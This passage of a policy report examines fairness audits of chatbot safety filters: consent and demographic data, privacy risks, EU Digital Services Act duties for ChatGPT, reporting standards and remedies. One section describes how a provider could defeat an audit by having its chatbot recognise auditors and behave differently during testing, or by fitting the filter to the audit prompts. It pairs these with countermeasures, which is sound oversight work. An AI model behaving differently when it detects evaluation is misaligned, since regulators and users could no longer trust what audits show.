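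He and colleagues also asked 833 job seekers in Europe what would make them take part in an audit. When people ranked features directly, they put privacy first. When they chose between whole scenarios, payment and the audit's purpose mattered more, and they were more willing to share when the request covered more data and wider uses. The researchers suspect that people thought broader sharing would do more for fairness. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a provider could get consent to collect very broad data by describing a worthy purpose. A high sign-up rate therefore wouldn't show that people had understood the risks.

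Data also has gaps when people are free to refuse. LinkedIn, for example, had a 6% response rate. These gaps are a loss, but the only way to avoid them entirely is to take data from people who would have refused.

### Categories that don't fit

One of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees worked with four gender options: male, female, custom and unknown. "Custom" didn't mean non-binary, and "unknown" mixed people who had refused to answer with people who had left the question blank. LinkedIn lets members describe themselves in their own words, but may then file "Korean" under "East Asian".

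Finer categories describe people better but soon create too many groups to test. Five attributes with four options each make 1,024 combinations. An audit would need about 2.4 million harmless messages to cover them all, at the 2,300 per group calculated earlier. Regulators sometimes let auditors drop small groups instead. New York City's rules for hiring tools let auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, which Bogen notes may exclude Native Americans.

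Andrus and Villeneuve's deeper worry is that comparing racial groups encourages readers to look for the cause in the group instead of in how others treat it. If an audit reports that a filter blocks more messages from Black users, some readers will decide that Black users write more harmful messages. Reporting false positive rates helps, because they are calculated only from harmless messages.

An audit's categories only need to be good enough to reveal a fault in the safety system, not to settle who anyone is. The audit can let people choose several categories, add their own and change their answers later. For a group too small to measure reliably, interviews with 20 members would probably reveal more than an error rate with a huge margin of uncertainty.

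### Guessing about people who haven't said

When someone declines to state her religion, a program that guesses it from her surname overrides her choice. Bogen points out that a guess can harm a person by misdescribing her if it's wrong or exposing her if it's right. Fairness specialists disagree about whether to guess. Those in American finance told Andrus and colleagues that they estimate race from names and addresses, as their regulator did, while one in recruitment was "deeply opposed" to guessing.

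The argument for guessing is that missing data could otherwise hide discrimination. US civil rights enforcement has relied on this argument for decades. Employers have to report the race of their staff, and if an employee won't state it, the employer records what it observes. But that tradition mostly concerns race and ethnicity, and it doesn't support guessing people's disability or sexual orientation. Guessing may not even help the people concerned, since Xin and colleagues found that wrong guesses can hide part of a disparity.

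People who refused to say which group they belong to are different from people whom nobody asked, so a provider should ask first and shouldn't guess about anyone who refuses. It can still look for patterns without labelling individuals. Twitter's researchers, for instance, compared the effects of its timeline algorithm across counties with different racial mixes, and reported the results as facts about counties. A finding that a filter blocks more harmless messages from mostly Black areas is weaker than a finding about Black users, but it's enough to justify a closer look.

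### Audits as cover for a harmful system

A chatbot's account monitoring could report harmless users to the police on flimsy evidence, equally often in every ethnic group, and still pass an audit that compared false positive rates. The company could then advertise the result. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that whoever holds the data largely decides what counts as fair, and that for some systems the main harm comes from using them at all. In those cases, collecting demographic data draws attention to the part of the problem that looks fixable.

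Refusing to collect data wouldn't stop a company from praising its own fairness, while a published disparity gives critics evidence to cite. Critics lose that benefit if the company picks the measure and publishes only flattering results. Andrus and colleagues recommend that, before collecting any data, organisations agree on a goal and on how their staff will be able to pursue it. One could go further and argue that a provider that won't commit to correcting the disparities it finds shouldn't ask users which groups they belong to, because those users would bear all the risks and gain nothing.

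### Reading chats to find out who someone is

People tell chatbots about illnesses, expired visas or a sexuality they have hidden from their parents. A provider could search for such messages to learn how its filter treats groups that few users would say they belong to in a survey. The provider already holds the messages and scans them for misuse, so the extra intrusion might seem small.

But unlike a safety filter, which records what a message asks for, this search would record which group its writer belongs to. She told the chatbot about her visa to get help with it. The benefit and the risk also fall on different people. Undocumented migrants as a group would gain if a filter stopped blocking harmless questions about asylum, but the person whose name is in the table could be deported.

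That risk is plausible. Stanford CIS (2025) describes what may be the first US federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Investigators sought to identify a suspect in a child abuse case from prompts he had described to an undercover agent. Few people would object to that use, but it shows that investigators can trace a prompt back to a person. With a table of users' inferred immigration status, they could find people without starting from a prompt. Andrus and Villeneuve note that US immigration authorities have already bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

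The search could also discourage people from seeking help, even though the audit is meant to protect their access to it. When users of Grindr, a dating app for gay men, learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it. People might stop asking chatbots about HIV or visas for the same reason.

Fairness to a group doesn't justify searching its members' private messages to identify them. An auditor can get much of the benefit more safely by measuring how often the filter blocks harmless questions *about* asylum or HIV, without linking the questions to accounts or guessing who wrote them. This method would miss a filter that reacts to, for example, gay slang in messages about cooking. Volunteers could help fill that gap by donating their chats for the audit.

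### What each safeguard answers

| Safeguard | Objections it answers best | Objections it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary panel | Forced consent; guesses about people who refuse | Leaks; poor categories |
| Trusted third party | Reuse by the provider; leaks from the provider | Government demands to the third party; poor categories |
| Aggregate-only results | Exposure of individuals in the results | Forced consent; poor categories; audits as cover |
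| Community control | Poor categories; companies defining fairness alone | Government demands; risks to people who never joined |

The choice of third party matters. The job seekers in He and colleagues' study trusted research centres more than companies, and participants in *Towards democratic data agency* (2025) were generally willing to share data with public institutions. But the University of Pennsylvania is a research institution, and the agency that demanded its list is a public institution. Moving the list from a company to a public body does little for people who fear their government. Dividing the answers between institutions in several countries would protect them better. Andrus and colleagues add that a third party also faces the awkward questions about categories and remedies, and may leave them unanswered.

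Publishing only totals hides individuals but gives them no say over what the data is used for. It can also hide small groups. Meta's system for housing advertisements, for example, merged Native American, Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial people into one category to meet its privacy guarantees.

Communities can control their data through a data cooperative, where members pool their data and set the terms together, or a data trust, where an independent trustee does this for them. Some Indigenous tribes that ran their own data collection rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by fraction of ancestry. Payment alone doesn't give people this control. When a contractor offered Māori speakers $45 an hour to record their language for an AI tool, advocates of Māori data rights called such projects a new form of colonisation and said they would rather build their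 own tools.

Companies can involve communities without going that far. Airbnb developed its method with Color of Change, a civil rights organisation. Partnership on AI (2025), a nonprofit that brings together companies and campaigners, recommends defining fairness jointly and renewing consent over time. But members of a community disagree, so a company can choose to consult only those who agree with it. Data from people who join can also expose similar people who didn't. Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that many cooperatives will form unless something compels companies to deal with them.

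A provider could combine all four safeguards. Community groups would choose the questions, an outside body would put them to volunteers, several institutions would hold the fragments, and the provider would see only totals. People who trust none of these organisations would still be missing from the data. It's better to accept that gap than to fill it by guessing when the attribute is something like immigration status, where people could lose their homes if they were exposed.

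## Running the audit, publishing it and acting on it

Testing a safety system requires access to it, which the provider usually controls. There are four kinds of auditor, and each works under different limits.

| Auditor | What they can see | What they can publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own team | Messages, filter scores, flags and unreleased models | Whatever the company approves | The provider |
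| An auditor hired under EU law | All the data the audit needs, plus staff and test systems | A full report, from which the provider can remove confidential parts | The provider |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Decisions and reports, without business secrets | The public, partly through fees on the largest services |
| Independent researchers | The product as users see it, and internal data if the law grants access | Their findings, except confidential data | Universities, charities or newspapers |

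*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) calls an audit second-party if the company commissions it from a contractor, and third-party if the auditor has no contract with the company. The "independent" audits that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of the largest online services are therefore second-party audits. Companies undergo them "at their own expense", according to an official summary on EUR-Lex. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, gives auditors the right to access personal data and computer systems and to interview staff.

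An internal team can run tests that no outsider can, such as replaying a million real prompts under different names, but its employer decides what to publish. OpenAI's researchers checked refusal rates in that study but gave no figures. Regulators can withhold information too. The European Ombudsman (2026) found that the Commission's refusal to release a large social media platform's 2023 risk assessment to a member of the public was maladministration.

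A sensible arrangement would be for the internal team to take the measurements, a hired auditor to check the team's samples and calculations, and researchers to test the public product without telling the team or the auditor.

### A yearly cycle

An audit once a year would miss most changes to a chatbot, so the yearly report should rest on smaller tests throughout the year.

1. Set the scope. The provider lists the filters, products, languages and groups it will test, using complaints and appeals as a guide. It also decides how large a disparity would require action, for example one percentage point in the false positive rate, and publishes the plan.
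2. Test before release. The team runs the old and new versions on the same labelled texts and matched prompts. This shows whether a disparity has grown even when people disagree about some of the labels.
3. Monitor. Each month, reviewers label a random sample of blocked and unblocked messages in each language. With 2,300 harmless messages per language they can usually tell a 2% false positive rate from a 1% rate. Smaller gaps need several months of data.
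4. Repeat the tests after each change. If only a cut-off has changed, the team can recalculate the error rates from stored scores in minutes. A new filter needs the full set of labelled texts, and a new model needs the matched prompts as well.
5. Make a named person respond. That person accepts or rejects each finding in writing by a deadline and can delay a release. Otherwise the findings may end up on a shelf, as some did at the companies that Andrus and colleagues studied.

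### ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine"

EU law now requires part of this cycle for one chatbot. In a notice of 31 August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission put ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest category, for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. From January 2027, OpenAI will have three new duties that matter here:

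- It must assess the risks its service creates and reduce them. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that it must do this every year and before adding any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law firm expects this to be harder for AI companies, because their models change so often.
- It must pay for an independent audit every year. The first covers a period that starts four months after the designation, and the auditor has a year from then to finish, so the public may not see the report until 2028.
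- It must give researchers access to data. Researchers whom a regulator has vetted can request internal data to study these risks, and others can collect whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

The Commission supervises all this together with Ireland's media regulator. The European Commission also gains the power to investigate ChatGPT and "any related system".

These duties can cover a filter that over-blocks one group's messages, but they don't guarantee that anyone will measure the over-blocking. The risks OpenAI must assess include harm to fundamental rights. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, lists free expression and non-discrimination among these rights. Over-blocking one group could harm both.

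The duties may not extend beyond search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so duties limited to search would leave out more than half of them. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. The case is stronger for a prompt filter if it screens messages before ChatGPT decides whether to search.

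A bigger weakness is that these duties don't specifically require OpenAI to calculate or publish error rates by group. Under the European Commission's audit rules, auditors must check whether a provider considered differences between regions and languages, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. But they only have to test an algorithm if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or think a test is necessary. A report from the Board can raise such doubts, and its July 2026 report includes complaints that automated moderation works poorly in languages other than English. An auditor could cite these complaints to justify testing ChatGPT's filter in Maltese, for example, although they were about other services.

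Comparing users by language is also the easiest comparison legally. Hired auditors are entitled to personal data, but Article 4a forbids providers from sharing data on religion or ethnicity collected under that article. It's unclear how the two rules apply together.

Vetted researchers may get more access. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, is already using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for the number of blocked prompts in each language and a labelled sample, though OpenAI might object that the sample would expose private chats.

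### What earlier audits found about discrimination

Nineteen services published the first DSA audits in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that auditors mostly checked whether companies had documented their risk assessments, not whether the assessments were right. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found no sign of large-scale testing. In its audit of YouTube, EY warned that algorithms may "introduce biases of the human programmer" and gave this as a reason to offer no assurance about the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, which an audit for discrimination would have to examine.

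The auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress gave no opinion on risk assessment because the Commission was already investigating those companies. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave a negative one. X refused to carry out the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

Companies acknowledge the risk. The Board quotes Facebook's 2025 assessment, which lists "language/dialect limitations of human reviewers or classifiers" among the ways risks to free expression can show up on Facebook. But the Board's own section on non-discrimination contains no error rate for any group. It mostly describes hateful content, barriers for disabled users and gaps in moderation that campaigners had noticed.

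The figures that companies do publish are hard to rely on. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the audits of nineteen services and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency data. Trujillo and colleagues found that the reports of all eight platforms they examined had faults in consistency and completeness. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concludes that the assessments, in their current form, are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability.

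The newest risk reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) came out at the end of 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets an AI assistant search the reports and cite the page. This makes it much easier to check what each company wrote about dialect, for instance. The European Commission has also asked for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*), so campaigners can ask for error rates by language.

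### How a provider can defeat an audit

A chatbot provider could recognise an auditor, for example from new accounts on a university network that send hundreds of similar prompts, and make its system behave more fairly during the audit. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Even if the provider is honest, its account monitoring might flag the audit as an attack and refuse more prompts than usual, which could make the results wrong.

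To check for this, the auditor can send the same harmless prompts through accounts the provider knows about and through volunteers' ordinary accounts. If the filter blocks 2% by one route and 4% by the other, about 1,140 prompts per route will usually be enough to detect the difference. A hired auditor can also draw real messages from the logs. Under the Commission's rules, the provider must not interfere with that sample, and errors in a test environment it supplies count as misstatements.

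A provider can also keep measuring until it likes the result. Suppose a filter has a real disparity that an audit would detect 80% of the time. If the provider runs the audit five times, there is a 67% chance that at least one run will find nothing significant (1 − 0.8⁵), and it can publish only that run. It could do the same with different cut-offs, groups or definitions of a refusal. Holznagel reports that EY left the interpretation of ambiguous terms to Meta when it audited Facebook. A provider with that freedom could define "harmless" to exclude slang that its filter handles badly.

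The usual countermeasure is to fix the measures, groups and sample sizes in advance, then report every run. The Commission's rules require auditors to design their methods beforehand and disclose any changes, but readers see the original plan only when the audit is over. Publishing a dated plan before the first test would be more convincing.

Providers can change auditors more easily, as X did, when they choose and pay their own. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and bill the provider, though the auditor might then know less about the provider's systems.

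Finally, the provider can change the system once the audit is over. It might loosen a filter for the test and tighten it a week later, or train the filter on the auditor's prompts so that the disparity disappears only on those prompts. An auditor can detect a later change by sending a small set of prompts every day, and training on the test by keeping half of the prompts secret. If the disparity is 0.2 percentage points on the published prompts and 1.8 on the secret ones, the provider has fitted the filter to the published prompts without fixing the disparity on others.

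The provider could also publish a digital fingerprint of the audited model, a short code calculated from its files that changes if anyone alters them. A regulator could later compare this code with one for the model in use to check that they match, but outsiders couldn't because they can't see the files.

### What the report should disclose

A reader who can't repeat the audit needs enough detail to judge it:

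- who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the provider removed before publication
- the dates, the versions of the model and filters, and whether the auditor used the app or an API
- who labelled the messages, under which rules, and how the results change with labels from members of the affected group
- the number of messages and mistakes behind every rate, for both false positives and false negatives
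- every comparison in the original plan, including those that found nothing or that the auditor dropped
- how much the results vary when the auditor repeats the test for the same group, since a gap no larger than that may be chance
- how many people have no group label, and how often the filter blocks them

An omission is less serious if the report discloses it. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) states on its first page that it omits obligations for which the auditor had too little evidence.

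An invented example shows why the number of missing labels matters.

| | Harmless messages | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% (1.6–2.4%) |
| Group B | 5,000 | 150 | 3.0% (2.5–3.5%) |
| Group unknown | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% (4.6–5.4%) |

Without the last row, the report would show a one-point disparity against group B. But people without a label sent half the messages, and the filter blocked them most often. Even if those messages came equally from A and B, the true disparity could range from 4.5 points against A to 5.5 points against B, depending on which group sent the 500 that were blocked.

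A follow-up report also has to give each group's rates before and after the correction, because a disparity can close in several ways.

| | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Harmful messages let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| The filter gets better at judging B's messages | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| The filter gets stricter with A | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| The filter gets much looser with everyone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40% |

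In all three cases the provider could announce that it had eliminated the disparity. But in the third row, group B's users are no better off and group A's are worse off, and in the last row four times as many harmful messages get through. The Commission's rules call for auditors to compare risks before and after a correction, which would reveal these effects if the auditors used error rates.

### Remedies and what they cost

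Retraining the filter on more balanced data is usually the best remedy, because it can reduce one group's false positives without letting more harmful messages through. Dixon and colleagues shrank the gaps between identity words by just over a quarter and lost almost no accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, retraining with a small number of dialect prompts nearly closed the gap. Both teams worked with research models, so a provider should check the results on new messages from real users.

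A new cut-off is much quicker to introduce, but it always reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. In the earlier invented example, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the false positive rate for texts about group B from 14% to 6%, but increased the share of harmful texts that got through from 6% to 20%. If 1% of 100,000 texts about B are harmful, the filter will wrongly block 7,920 fewer harmless texts and miss 140 more harmful ones. That is about 57 fewer wrongful blocks for each extra harmful text missed, compared with only 22 for texts about group A. Whether the change is worth making for either group depends on the type of harm, since most people would accept a few more insults getting through but not more instructions for building a bomb.

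Sometimes the provider needs to rewrite the rule itself. It could explicitly allow counter-speech, which quotes hatred to criticise it. Hartmann and colleagues found that counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the false positives they sampled, so even a perfectly applied exception would remove only that share. Some people would also use the exception to disguise abuse as criticism. A stricter rule, such as a ban on removing hijabs from pictures, would protect more people but block some harmless requests.

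Human review can help more, but it takes a lot of work. The filter from the beginning of this report wrongly blocked 198 of 9,900 harmless messages and missed 20 of 100 harmful ones. Suppose reviewers check everything it blocks, and release 90% of the harmless messages and 5% of the harmful ones. Wrongful blocks fall from 198 to about 20, and missed harmful messages rise from 20 to 24. The reviewers have to read 278 of every 10,000 messages, which would be 2.78 million a day for a service that handles 100 million. Human review therefore makes more sense for account bans than for every blocked message.

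Reviewers can also create a disparity where the filter had none. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages from both groups, but reviewers recognise 90% of the mistakes affecting group A and only 60% of those affecting group B, the final rates of wrongful blocking will be 0.2% for group A and 0.8% for group B. Reviewers who know the relevant dialects would reduce this problem.

Answering appeals faster shortens the harm from mistakes but doesn't prevent them, and it helps only the people who appeal. Suppose a provider wrongly bans 1,000 people from each of groups A and B, 20% of those banned in A and 5% of those banned in B appeal, and every appeal succeeds. If the provider answers in one day instead of ten, group A gets back 1,800 days of access in total and group B only 450. The provider should therefore also make it easier to appeal, for example by accepting appeals in more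 languages.

The DSA requires online platforms to respond to complaints in a timely manner, and Holznagel notes that Facebook treats 72 hours as timely. OpenAI may not owe ChatGPT's users the same duty, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

If a filter scores group B's harmless messages too high, the most direct correction is to raise the cut-off for B. This can equalise the false positive rates without changing anything for group A, but it is one of the hardest remedies to use.

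In the US, a cut-off based on a user's race may count as intentional discrimination. In the EU, Article 4a lets a provider use sensitive data to correct bias but requires it to delete the data afterwards. The provider could argue that the separate cut-off is itself the correction, but it would then need to know every user's group for as long as it used the filter. An audit needs this information only for a sample of users and for a limited time.

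In practice, many of the group labels would be wrong or missing. Suppose a higher cut-off reduces the false positive rate for members of group B from 4% to 2%, but the provider can identify only half of them. The group's overall rate falls to 3%, and the rate for the unidentified members stays at 4%. Some people from other groups would also get the higher cut-off by mistake. If the filter is more lenient with users who state a certain religion, abusers will state that religion too, and the people they target may well belong to it.

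Cut-offs for each language are more realistic, because the filter can identify the language from the message and the provider doesn't have to record anything about the user. But abusers can switch languages as well. If the filter lets through 10% of harmful messages in English and 25% in Polish, people will soon learn to ask in Polish. The provider therefore has to measure each language's false negative rate before it raises the cut-off for that language.
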